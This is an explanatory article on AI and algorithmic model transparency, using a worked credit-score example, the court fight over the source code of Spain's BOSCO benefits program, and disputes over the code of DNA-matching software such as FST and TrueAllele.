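# Model transparency in AI: disclosing a model's code and how its inputs lead to its outputs

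## What counts as information about the inner workings of a model

Model transparency is access to information about the inner workings of an artificial intelligence (AI) model: its code, the numbers set during its training, and evidence of how its inputs lead to its outputs. A model is a function that takes in a description of a case, such as a loan application, a photograph or a typed question, and returns a result, such as a score, a label or a paragraph of text. Banks, benefit offices and social media companies run models whose results matter to people who have never seen how the models work. An applicant may want this information to learn why a bank turned her down, an engineer to find a fault, and a regulator to check for discrimination.

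These people do not all need the same information, and the owners of models seldom offer all of it. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, object to treating an algorithm as either disclosed or not. An owner can release the input variables, the general form of the model, the weight on each feature, the source code, the designers' objective or the training data, and can release each to a different audience. Owners usually defend secrecy by citing trade secrets and the risk of "gaming", in which people change their behaviour to get a result they do not deserve. Gaming does happen in credit scoring. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that a borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which does not make her any more able to repay.

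### The parts of a model

Inputs are the information about a case that the model receives. The architecture is the arrangement of operations that the computer applies to the inputs, such as multiplying, adding, and comparing a sum with a limit. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers used in those operations. Source code is the human-readable text in which programmers write the operations for a computer to carry out. The output is the result, such as a number or an essay.

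In a hand-written program such as a tax calculator, people choose both the rules and the numbers, and both normally appear in the source code. In a learned model, people write the code for a training procedure, which adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit a body of example data. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, notes that such a system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. Programmers write only the first. The details of the second are stored in a file of numbers, which has billions of entries for a large language model. A company could therefore publish all of its source code without disclosing what its model computes.

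### One credit score, disclosed piece by piece

Suppose a bank scores applicants with a single line of arithmetic,

score = 300 + 0.5 × weekly income − 40 × missed payments,

and grants credit to anyone who reaches 500. An applicant with a weekly income of 500 and two missed payments scores 300 + 250 − 80 = 470, and the bank refuses her. How much she can find out about the refusal depends on what the bank lets her see.

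With the list of inputs alone, she knows that the bank looked at her income and missed payments and, if the list is complete, that it did not look at her age or address. That is enough for her to check the facts, and she may find that one of the missed payments was not hers. But she does not know how much weight either input carries.

Suppose the bank shows her the formula but replaces the numbers with letters: a + b × income − c × missed payments, where a, b and c are all positive. She can now tell that extra income always raises her score, that a fifth missed payment lowers it as much as the first, and that enough extra income will always make up for a missed payment. But she cannot compute her own score or tell how close she came. Cofone and Strandburg propose, as one option, releasing redacted code, which could show how a hiring system processes résumés while hiding the weightings. A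 reader of that code would be in roughly the same position as she is.

The full formula settles everything about the calculation. Credit requires a score of at least 500, and a little rearranging turns that requirement into

weekly income ≥ 400 + 80 × missed payments.

With two missed payments, she needed to earn 560 a week, so she fell short by 60. With one missed payment, her present income would have given her 510 points and the credit. The rearranged formula also shows that the bank's policy is to refuse credit to anyone who earns less than 400 a week, even with no missed payments, which she could not have guessed from her own refusal.

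Even so, she does not know why a missed payment lowers the score by 40 points and not 20, or whether people who score 470 default more often than people who score 510. Finding out whether they do would require data on who defaulted. Cofone and Strandburg propose that owners publish an "error profile", the rates at which a system wrongly approves and wrongly rejects people, for the whole population and for groups within it. A bank could publish its error profile to show how well the score works without revealing any of the formula.

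Pairs of inputs and outputs are another kind of evidence, and their value depends on who chose the inputs. Suppose the applicant obtains three records, for people with incomes of 400, 500 and 600, missed payments of three, two and one, and scores of 380, 470 and 560. The formula 20 + 0.9 × income reproduces all three scores exactly, and so does 650 − 90 × missed payments, although each leaves out one of the two factors. Because missed payments fall by one each time income rises by 100, these records can't separate the effects of the two.

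Someone who can submit invented applications does much better. An income of zero with no missed payments returns a score of 300, an income of 500 with none returns 550, and an income of 500 with two returns 470. A tester who already knows the form of the formula can work out all three of its numbers from these scores. If the bank returns only yes or no, she can still find the incomes at which decisions change from refusal to approval (400, 480 and 560 for zero, one and two missed payments), but she cannot work out the score. A different formula, 600 + income − 80 × missed payments with a pass mark of 1,000, would produce the same decisions for every applicant. A tester who does not know the form of the formula can be sure only of the cases she tried. The program might contain an extra line that refuses everyone with more than ten missed payments, and she would discover it only if she tested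 such a case.

### Logic, code and run

A common way to sort this information comes from *AI in Financial Services* (Ostmann and Dorobantu, 2021), a report for the Alan Turing Institute. PyKale's course notes *System transparency*, which follow this scheme, divide "system logic" information into three kinds: which input variables the system relies on, how it transforms them into outputs, and under what conditions it would return a particular output. The notes give the example of a credit score calculated as 200 + 0.5 × weekly income, where a score of 600 requires a weekly income of £800.

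The refused applicant's questions fit the scheme. The list of inputs covers only which variables the bank uses, while the full formula covers all three kinds. Splitting her score among its causes, with 250 points from income and minus 80 from missed payments, is a simple case of feature attribution. The statement "you would have got the credit with 60 more a week" is a counterfactual explanation.

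With more complicated models, some of the three kinds of information are harder to get than others. According to PyKale, one can generally still identify a machine-learning model's input variables, but the model may be too complex for anyone to read the transformation, or the conditions for a given output, from its formal expression. For a chatbot, even the list of inputs is nearly uninformative, since the input is simply all the text in front of it. Investigators then have to work indirectly. Many of their tools, including the popular LIME and SHAP, alter the inputs and record how the outputs change, without needing access to the model's formula or code. According to the notes, such tools cannot fully substitute for a system that people can interpret directly.

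Creel divides transparency differently, by level of the computing system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. For the credit score, functional transparency means knowing that the program weighs income against missed payments and compares the total with 500. Structural transparency would include knowing what the code does when someone leaves the missed-payments field blank. Run transparency means knowing what data went into the computer on the day of the refusal. If a clerk had entered another customer's missed payment under the applicant's name, the applicant would have lost credit she qualified for even though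 the formula and the code were correct.

Creel argues, using examples from science, that one form of transparency does not guarantee another. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results, which revealed coding errors unknown to their field. They already understood the algorithm, but the errors were in its implementation. Over the years, climate modellers add "kludges", local patches that make the program run but have no basis in theory, so the tidy description of the model may no longer match what the program does. Run transparency matters for telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, a fault that reading the code would not reveal.

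Creel's most telling example from AI is the neural network. The credit score closely resembles a perceptron, a device from 1958 that returns one if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and zero otherwise. Engineers can stack such units into larger networks. Someone who has the weights and an input image could in principle trace every unit's response, layer by layer, and predict how the network will classify the image. Creel grants that in this sense, at least for smaller networks, they know how the code works. Without further analysis, though, they would not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed, which Creel counts as a lack of functional transparency. Unlike an applicant who has the full credit formula, someone with all of a network's weights may still not have anything that a person would recognise as a rule.

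### Being allowed to see and being able to understand

Disclosure, which means letting people see a model's inner workings, has to be kept separate from intelligibility, which means people can make sense of what they see. The two are easily confused in ordinary talk. According to the abstract of *Seeing without knowing*, an article on the limits of transparency as an ideal, people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

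Burrell, in *How the machine thinks*, separated three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms together with the scale at which they operate. A court order can end secrecy, and a lay reader who cannot follow code can turn to someone who can. Neither helps much with the third source, which Burrell described as a mismatch between optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and the way people reason. Rudin drew a similar line in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where a "black box" is either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, such as a deep neural network published on a public website, or a proprietary function, such as a simple formula that a bank keeps secret.

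Lipton gives three standards for understanding a fully disclosed model. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third standard, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model like the credit score, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that there was no such guarantee for deep learning.

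Anyone can simulate the credit score with a pencil, but nobody could if it had 5,000 inputs, even though it would still be a plain weighted sum and the bank would have hidden nothing. Lipton concluded that linear models, lists of rules and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a sufficiently unwieldy one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also warned against trusting decomposability too readily. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Similarly, the bank's 40 points for a missed payment may not measure the effect of the missed payment alone. If the bank fitted that number to past loans, it could well change once someone adds total debt to the inputs.

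Creel considers simulatability too weak a test if it means following only one calculation. A program may be easy to trace on an input that makes it stop at once with an error message, but impossible to follow on any other. Her own standard requires knowing how the parts of the code relate, which would let a person predict what the program will do with inputs nobody has tried. This seems the better standard for an auditor, who has to consider future applicants, though a refused applicant may need to know only the path that led to her refusal.

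Unlike disclosure, intelligibility also depends on the reader. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, remarks that "transparency" and "opacity" can refer either to properties of AI systems or to what people can know, and much of the quarrel over source code comes from confusing the two. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) holds in its *Transparency and explainability* principle for AI that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, because they may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome and may be trade secrets. Energy-system modellers take nearly the opposite view. *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models* (2020) calls public code and data "necessary but insufficient" for model transparency. Public code lets outsiders reproduce a result, but they may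 struggle to understand the model without good documentation. The paper praises one energy model whose makers describe it in plain English, in algebra and in code.

The OECD has in mind a person affected by a decision, while the energy modellers are thinking of a colleague who wants to repeat an analysis. The OECD's point about complexity also shows less than it seems to. Cofone and Strandburg agree that the public might not be able to do much with redacted code, but conclude that independent auditors or an expert agency should receive such material as well.

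### Other things that people call transparency

A bank could tell its customers that software assesses their applications and fairly call that transparency. The OECD principle puts this kind of disclosure first. The customers would know that a model exists, but not what inputs it uses. The bank could also describe its training data, including which past loans it used and which kinds of borrower were missing from them. That description might give good reason to doubt the 40-point penalty, but nobody could use it to compute a score. Transparency about the development process covers who approved the system, what tests it passed, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

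A model's data can matter more than its formula. Creel discusses risk scores that courts use to predict reoffending, which often rely on records of earlier arrests. If police arrest some racial groups more readily than others for the same conduct, the data will contain that bias, and someone who inspected only the algorithm and the code could not identify it.

Writers disagree about what counts as information about a model's inner workings. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) surveyed the literature and tabulated seven definitions of transparency from fields including privacy policy, reproducible research and fairness. They complain that the word has so many meanings that policymakers and engineers misunderstand each other. Their headings separate factors related to data, systems and outputs. No one seems to have introduced "model-related transparency"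 as a distinct term, and the closest phrase in the survey is the heading on "data-related" factors.

"Model transparency" has narrow and wide uses. Ostmann and Dorobantu use it for both a system's logic and its development process. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish it from data transparency and outcome transparency but include the reasons for selecting a model. *Predictive modelling of brain disorders with magnetic resonance imaging*, a review, uses it to mean reporting the architecture, the training schedule and the settings that researchers choose before training, and encourages them to share the weights too. The narrow use covers the code, the parameters and the path from inputs to outputs. Its practical advantage is that it picks out the information someone could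 use to work out, or at least test, what the model will do with a given case.

Wider uses of the term "transparency" suit other purposes, and the general public may prefer them. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. All three groups wanted transparency mainly to ensure accuracy and privacy. Only 28% of the users thought that current practice met their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders. The researchers recruited participants partly online and partly through their own contacts, so the exact percentages may not be representative, but the gap is wide. They also report that many companies still do not disclose even the size and architecture of their models.

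Source code is the hardest item to classify. PyKale's *Process transparency* lists it as information about the development process, alongside test results and dataset summaries and separate from the system's logic. This is reasonable for a learned model, since much of the code concerns training and the numbers that decide a case are stored elsewhere. But it makes little sense for a hand-written program, because anyone who can read the code can see the logic.

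## The source code of BOSCO, a Spanish benefits program

BOSCO is a hand-written program that Spain's ministry for the ecological transition (MITECO) uses to check who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for households in difficulty. According to *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025*, it determines whether an applicant meets the requirements for a "vulnerable consumer" or a "severely vulnerable consumer". In 2018 the discount was 25% or 40%, according to a press note from Spain's competition regulator, CNMC (2018).

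The programmers wrote BOSCO's rules to match the regulations on the discount. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, argues that a program that cannot adapt is not an AI system under the EU's AI Act, though another Spanish jurist, Ponce Solé, thinks the Act applies. Either way, a reader could learn the whole decision logic from BOSCO's code. The recommendation code that the social network X published, by contrast, leaves out learned parameters.

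### The refused applicants

A 2009 law created the discount. A 2016 court ruling required the government to tighten the rules, and everyone who already received the discount had to register again by the end of 2018. *Spain*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, reports that close to 1.5 million beneficiaries had been approved by the deadline, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. More than half a million people had been refused.

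The software can't account for most of that gap. Some people had never heard of the discount, and the paperwork put others off. But Tahirí Moreno writes that errors in BOSCO's configuration led it to refuse thousands of vulnerable people who met the requirements. The sums were small but mattered to the people concerned. By AlgorithmWatch's figures, the discount would save €85 a year for someone earning less than €940 a month, and €137 for someone earning less than €470.

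People applied to their electricity company, which consulted BOSCO and received an answer without reasons. Because the company formally turned them down, refused applicants could only complain to the consumer authorities, according to Tahirí Moreno, and nobody heard their side before the refusal.

Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies, had been reporting on the new rules since 2017. Its staff found the application process so confusing that they built an eligibility calculator with the competition regulator. La Marea (2018) reported on the project in June 2018, and by the summer of 2019 the calculator had helped more than 300,000 people, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). The calculator applied the same regulations as BOSCO, so if it found someone eligible and BOSCO refused her, at least one of the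 two was wrong or had the wrong data.

### Finding errors without the code

Dozens of people phoned Civio to say they had wrongly lost the discount. In 2018, according to El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, Civio asked the ministry for the technical specification, the results of the tests that compared the program with its specification, the source code, and anything else the developers had delivered that would show how BOSCO worked. The ministry did not reply, so Civio complained to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance, Spain's freedom-of-information authority. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release the documentation and test results but let it withhold the code.

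According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, a public file on the case, the ministry responded with a functional analysis, which describes what a program is supposed to do, and a set of use cases. Civio could now compare the regulations, the functional analysis, and what had happened to the people who called. If the analysis departs from the regulations, the ministry specified the wrong rule, and the programmers may have followed it faithfully. If the two agree and an eligible person is still refused, the fault must lie in the code or in the data the program received. Civio had not seen the code, but it reports that the documents showed the software was turning down eligible applicants, and its staff worked with the authorities to reduce the damage.

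The problem could also lie in the regulations. La Marea reported that when the calculator came out, Civio was also asking for a change in the requirements, which Civio said had excluded widows. If a program correctly applies an unfair rule, reading its code will not reveal a bug.

### A widow's application in pseudocode

In AlgorithmWatch's example of a BOSCO error, a retired widow applies under the means test with an income over the limit. BOSCO rejects her automatically, although her status may still entitle her to the discount. The ministry's rule for pensioners, in MITECO's *Preguntas frecuentes*, requires them to receive the minimum pension and have no more than €500 a year in other income.

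The lines below are an illustration and not BOSCO's own code. Suppose that a household qualifies if it is a large family, or if it meets the pensioner rule, or if its income is at most €11,000 a year. A programmer writes this, and the computer stops at the first line that applies:

```
1  if income > 11000:                            refuse
2  if large_family:                              approve as large family
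3  if minimum_pension and other_income <= 500:   approve as pensioner
4  otherwise:                                    approve on income
```

The widow receives a minimum pension of €11,400 (also an invented figure) and €200 from savings, which makes €11,600. Line 1 refuses her. She satisfies the condition in line 3, but the computer never gets that far. The programmer should have put the income test after the other two:

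```
1  if large_family:                              approve as large family
2  if minimum_pension and other_income <= 500:   approve as pensioner
3  if income <= 11000:                           approve on income
4  otherwise:                                    refuse
```

Now line 2 approves her.

Someone who can't see the code but can submit the widow's details to the first version is told only "refuse". The rules entitle her to the discount, so this test proves that the program gives at least one wrong answer, but it doesn't show why. She would get the same answer from a program that had no pensioner rule, from one that compared her whole income with €500, or from a correct program that had received the wrong figure for her pension. If a second test, on a large family with an income of €60,000, also produced a refusal, that would suggest the income limit was the cause.

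Someone reading the code can see that line 1 refuses everyone over €11,000, so lines 2 and 3 can never qualify anyone above that limit. Every large family over the limit therefore loses the discount, including families who never complained. The code also shows which line to move. Eva Belmonte, Civio's director, gave AlgorithmWatch similar reasons for wanting the code: to confirm what applicants had told Civio and to check for other malfunctions. But the code would not reveal a wrong pension figure in the records that BOSCO consults.

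### Seven years in court

Civio went to court in June 2019. A central administrative court dismissed the case in December 2021, and the National Court (Audiencia Nacional) upheld that decision in April 2024. Both courts accepted the ministry's two main arguments, that the code was intellectual property and that releasing it would be dangerous. The first court also declined to consider releasing part of the code, because Civio had not asked for that at the administrative stage. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) describes its appeal to the Supreme Court, in which Civio complained that the government had itself presented facts in court that it had never presented to the Transparency Council.

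The Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025, in judgment 1119/2025, and ordered the government to provide the source code. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* accompanies a full English translation of the judgment. The court accepted automation as often essential to public services, but it gave weight to the fact that BOSCO made the decision itself, rather than advising an official, and gave no reasons. An error in the program would have a "multiplier effect", as Civio quotes the judgment, because it would deny the discount to thousands of people, whereas a clerk's mistake harms one. The court added that no independent authority supervised such programs.

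The judgment also relied on the premise that, without the code, nobody could verify that BOSCO translated the regulations correctly. Tahirí Moreno welcomes the ruling overall but disagrees with this premise. He argues that the conditions for the discount are fixed and leave officials no discretion, so an applicant can prove that BOSCO made an error by showing that she meets them. He adds that an official who compared the refusals with the applications would soon have noticed the errors. In his view, the real defects were that BOSCO gave no reasons and that no official checked its refusals, and access to the code does not make up for either. Spain's data protection agency has sanctioned the ministry for failing to guarantee human intervention, carry out an impact assessment, or tell applicants that the decisions were automated.

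He is right about the single applicant, and Civio's discoveries support him. His argument is weaker on errors that nobody has reported. Checking cases one at a time finds only the faults that those cases trigger, and it relies on poor households to dispute refusals that came without reasons. Officials would catch most wrongful refusals if they reviewed every one, but they were not doing so.

### The intellectual-property argument

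Spain's 2013 transparency law lets authorities withhold information if its release would harm intellectual property. In 2019, the Transparency Council accepted only this objection and rejected those based on national and public security. AlgorithmWatch repeatedly asked the ministry whose copyright it was protecting and got no concrete answer. Civio maintained that under Spanish law, copyright does not cover work done in public administrations.

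According to Tahirí Moreno, the Supreme Court held that programs can be intellectual property and that copyright protects their source code, but that this does not settle whether the public may see it. The government had pointed to what the judgment called a "mere risk of potential harm" and never explained what the harm would be. Protection also carries less weight when a public body owns the program and uses it to provide a public service, with no market to lose. The court gave more weight to Civio's interest in checking a program that protects people from energy poverty.

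The argument would be stronger for software that a company owns. For such cases the court suggested access under conditions that prevent unauthorised disclosure or use. AlgorithmWatch describes two German requests in which access came with conditions. In one, a citizen obtained the code of a popular website that compares party platforms, but only for himself. In the other, the requester had to go to the ministry and read the code of an auditing tool on a screen.

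### The security argument

The government supported its security argument with two technical reports. In one, the ministry's deputy director for information technology warned that someone with the code could mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's machines or reach applicants' personal data. In the other, an expert from the National Cryptologic Centre argued that opening any source code creates vulnerabilities. The first court had similarly reasoned that disclosure would weaken both BOSCO and the databases connected to it. The National Court upheld a government report that, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), also described a danger to the tax agency's data. It criticised Civio for not rebutting the reports.

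The Supreme Court conceded that publishing code can increase risk, but objected that the lower courts had accepted the reports without weighing the danger in this particular case. If the expert's general claim were enough, security concerns would block access to the code of every public program. Designers can usually foresee the risks of disclosure and strengthen a system against them. The code contains no applicants' data, but the court accepted that the chance of someone using it to break into the records counts as a security risk.

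The judges then wrote that openness could, "in equally hypothetical terms", improve security, because an authority that expects outsiders to read its code has reason to take more care, and independent readers may find weaknesses that its own staff missed. They cited Radar Covid, Spain's contact-tracing app during the pandemic, as an example. Tahirí Moreno adds that attackers have broken into Spanish public systems repeatedly in recent years, and that in 2021 an attack blocked the online office of the state employment service. These attacks show that keeping code secret is not enough to keep a system safe, though they don't show that publishing it is harmless.

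The court's answer is strongest on the burden of proof. It found that the government had to identify a specific danger serious enough to outweigh the public interest and had not done so, but it did not find that BOSCO's code was safe to release. Civio had also argued that the law obliges authorities to remove sensitive parts and release the rest, and that the ministry had never explained why it could not do so. The eligibility rules, which are what a benefits claimant needs, can probably be separated from the code that connects to other databases. The court did not rule expressly on partial access, though Tahirí Moreno thinks its remarks on conditions imply it.

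### Source code as public information

The Supreme Court held that source code is public information, which the ministry had denied. The ordinary law on access to documents therefore covers the programs that authorities use. Spanish jurists had disagreed about whether algorithms like BOSCO are regulations. The court said that they are neither regulations nor administrative acts.

Civio reads the judgment as applying to any public program that affects citizens. Tahirí Moreno reads it as directly affecting only BOSCO, although he expects other courts to follow its reasoning. The court said only that transparency "may require" access to source code, which leaves room for disagreement. It also said that authorities must explain their algorithms in a way citizens can understand, which is closer to what the EU's Court of Justice required in a credit-score case earlier that year. The Supreme Court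 is due to consider the issue again in a case about the program that the Madrid region uses in the draw for its civil-service selection panels, which it agreed to hear the day before the BOSCO judgment.

France had settled the status of source code sooner. Its freedom-of-information authority ruled in 2015 that source code was an administrative document, and the Digital Republic law of 2016 made this law. The government has since published the code of some programs, with installation instructions. But as FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* points out, the law requires release only in certain circumstances, and French courts have sometimes blocked it. In June 2019 France's highest administrative court ruled against publishing an algorithm that a university used to select students. People who request code in France therefore have a clearer right to it than Civio had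 in 2018, but they too can lose because of an exception.

Civio won the case, but at the end of 2025 the ministry had still not given it the code, and Civio made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, August 2026) describes a €25,000 grant for Civio to record which authorities were not complying with the ruling and what arguments they gave. Civio was also preparing new requests. Its first targets included algorithms in social security and the public employment services. Vink does not mention the ministry handing over BOSCO's code.

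## Source code and validation tests for DNA-matching software

A refused applicant can prove that BOSCO made a mistake by showing that she meets the rules for the discount. A defendant cannot check the result of probabilistic genotyping software this way. Crime laboratories use this software when a sample contains too little DNA, or DNA from too many people, for an analyst to interpret unaided. The program calculates a number for how strongly the sample points to the defendant, and there is no set of rules for looking up the correct number. Courts have therefore had to decide whether testing a program's outputs can replace reading its code.

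DNA-matching programs are usually statistical models whose equations people chose, not neural networks that learned from data. Much of the method can therefore be read in the code, as with BOSCO.

### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

Laboratories examine a standard set of locations (loci) on the chromosomes. At each locus, a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. Bove (2026), a federal appeals judge, explained in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* that more than two alleles at a locus suggest DNA from more than one person, but three alleles could come from two people or from three. Small samples are harder to interpret because an allele may fail to register (drop-out) or a stray DNA fragment may contaminate the sample (drop-in).

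The program compares two hypotheses. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, give the usual formula:

likelihood ratio = Pr(data if the suspect contributed) / Pr(data if he did not).

A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect and a ratio below 1 counts in his favour.

In an invented case, a gun's owner has alleles 10 and 12 at one locus, and a swab of the gun shows 10, 12 and 15, so a second person has probably touched it. The suspect has 12 and 15. If he was that person, and every allele registers, the probability that the swab would show these three alleles is 1. If a stranger touched the gun instead, the stranger must have a 15 and nothing outside 10, 12 and 15. Suppose allele 10 makes up 20% of the alleles in the population, and 12 and 15 make up 10% each. Then 7% of people fit, and the ratio of the two probabilities is 1/0.07, or about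 14. Programs multiply the ratios from all the loci, which is how results reach the trillions. Ten loci like this one would give about 350 billion.

Now suppose the suspect has 15 and 17. The swab shows no 17, so if he touched the gun, that allele must have dropped out. If the program assumes that each of the second person's alleles has a 2% chance of dropping out, the two probabilities are 0.0196 and 0.071, and their ratio is 0.28, which favours him. If it assumes 30% for the same swab and suspect, the probabilities are 0.21 and 0.076, and the ratio is 2.8, which counts against him.

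A likelihood ratio has no true value that an engineer can check it against, because it depends on assumptions like the drop-out rate. By contrast, an engineer can check a breathalyser against a blood sample. The ratio is also not the probability that the suspect touched the gun, because that probability depends on the rest of the evidence too.

### The undisclosed function in New York's program

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010 and used it in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. A state commission had approved it based on the office's own validation study, which used 439 mixtures of DNA from two or three known people. According to Matthews and colleagues, the office started using FST in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately, and brought it back in June with a new function that it did not report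 to the commission.

At each locus, the function adds up the frequencies of the detected alleles in each of four population groups. If the total reaches 97% in any group, the program leaves that locus out of the calculation. Totals above 100% make no sense but did occur, perhaps because of contamination, and the office dealt with them by discarding the locus. Sometimes the discarded locus would have helped the defendant. For example, dropping a locus with a ratio of 0.28 makes the final figure more than three times as large.

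In an account published by CSAFE, a forensic statistics research centre, defence lawyers describe building their own version of FST with the help of college interns. Its answers matched FST's in many cases but not in others, and the lawyers could not work out why. They worried that their own program was at fault. In late 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to give the code to another defence team. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer hired by that team, reviewed the code and found the undisclosed function. The judge later unsealed the code, and the news organisation ProPublica published it.

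Eugene Lien, an assistant director, replied for the laboratory in a June 2017 affidavit that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so had not needed the commission's approval.

Matthews and colleagues tested that statement by running the published program with the function switched on and then off. The function dropped data from 104 of the 439 mixtures, nearly a quarter. They made 28,000 comparisons between 40 of the affected mixtures and 700 people who had not contributed to them, and concluded that the function skewed results towards including innocent people. Their plots support that conclusion more than their tallies do. The ratio that the office would have reported was wrongly above 1 in 23 comparisons with the function on, and in 23 with it off. When the function changed a result's verbal label, such as "moderate" or "strong" support, the change more often favoured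 the innocent person.

There is a strong case that the laboratory should have disclosed the change, even though the case that FST was worse overall is weak. In five comparisons the function turned a correct exclusion into a false inclusion, and a defendant in that position could not have known. The office could have caught this without reading any code, by running the mixtures it had through both versions of the program and comparing the results. Defence lawyers could not do the same because they did not have both versions.

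In 2022 a New Jersey appeals court reversed a man's convictions in *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat*. The court held that prosecutors had not shown that FST was generally accepted, according to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service.

### State v. Pickett

In April 2017, police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and found a revolver and a ski mask along his escape route. Conventional DNA analysis linked him to part of the mask. Prosecutors used TrueAllele, a program owned by Cybergenetics, to analyze DNA from the revolver and the remaining samples, and the results identified him as a source. His lawyers asked for the program's source code, and the trial judge refused.

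The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It held that a defendant who shows a specific need may have access to the source code of novel genotyping software, along with its bug reports, change logs and other development records, to challenge its reliability before trial. A protective order from the court would limit who may see this confidential material and what they may do with it.

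The court reasoned that, since there was no true value to test against, the closest substitute was checking that the code did what the science required. It was also unimpressed by TrueAllele's 36 validation studies. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, had written six of those and advised on the seventh. None had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method, a check that the president's science advisers had called for in 2016. Upturn, a non-profit that filed a brief, added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than all the studies. FST's function was not validated for the same reason.

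The judges relied on three earlier examples of faulty code: FST, STRmix (a rival DNA program), and a breathalyser whose maker New Jersey's Supreme Court had ordered to disclose its code. The STRmix example is by far the weakest. The judges wrote that STRmix had produced "false results in sixty cases", but the newspaper article they cited reported that the old and new ratios appeared to be the same. They also conceded that STRmix's errors were first revealed by testing, not by reading the code. STRmix (2021) published a rebuttal within two weeks.

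Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, as Cybergenetics reported in *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). The trial court issued a protective order on 1 March 2021. A motion for leave to appeal followed three weeks later and is the last entry for the case in the company's list of rulings, *TrueAllele® Source Code*.

In *United States v. Ellis*, a gun case, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania (2021) followed *Pickett* and ordered Cybergenetics to produce the code. Cybergenetics counted 20 failed attempts by defence teams in recent years to get the code, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021).

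### The case for testing

A laboratory that mixes DNA from known donors can run the program on hundreds of such mixtures and count the wrong answers, because it knows whose DNA is in each one. This tests the theory and the code together. The count should reveal any bug that often changes answers, and a bug that never changes an answer does no harm to a defendant. Reading the code takes longer. Perlin told the *Pickett* court that TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code, which would take a person eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. The forensic DNA laboratories' own scientific working group calls for testing in its guidelines and does not require code review. In a New Jersey murder case in 2025, the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office made the same argument for STRmix, citing the "sheer volume" of tests on samples of known origin.

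The lack of a known true value is also less of an obstacle than the *Pickett* court supposed, because a laboratory can check a large batch of ratios even though nobody can check a single one. By definition, a result with a ratio of 1,000 is 1,000 times less probable if the suspect did not contribute DNA than if he did. People who did not contribute should therefore receive ratios of 1,000 or more at most once in 1,000 comparisons. If they receive them more often, the program is overstating the evidence.

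Perlin's 2014 study with Virginia's forensic laboratory found a false-positive rate of 0.005%, and the rate fell as the ratios rose. The study is useful evidence for ratios in the thousands. Nobody could run enough comparisons to test ratios in the trillions, so Perlin's estimate in *Anderson* of one error in 146 trillion can only be an extrapolation.

*Anderson* is the most important recent ruling for this side. Pennsylvania police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's ID, and TrueAllele returned a ratio of 11.5 trillion for his DNA on the gun. In March 2026 the federal appeals court for the region held that the evidence was reliable enough for trial and that he was not entitled to the code. His lawyers already had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and access to a computer running TrueAllele, with about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it on. Cybergenetics had also run the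 data through five unaffiliated programs, which gave similar ratios. That agreement is stronger evidence than another study by Perlin would be, because separate teams of programmers are unlikely to make the same coding mistake, although they may well share an assumption.

The two courts applied different legal tests. The *Pickett* court asked whether TrueAllele was generally accepted in the relevant scientific fields, and counted computer science among them. The *Anderson* court asked mainly whether the method could be tested, and considered forensic DNA identification the only relevant field. The EU's AI Act also puts testing first, giving regulators access to code only when tests prove insufficient.

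### What the tests leave out

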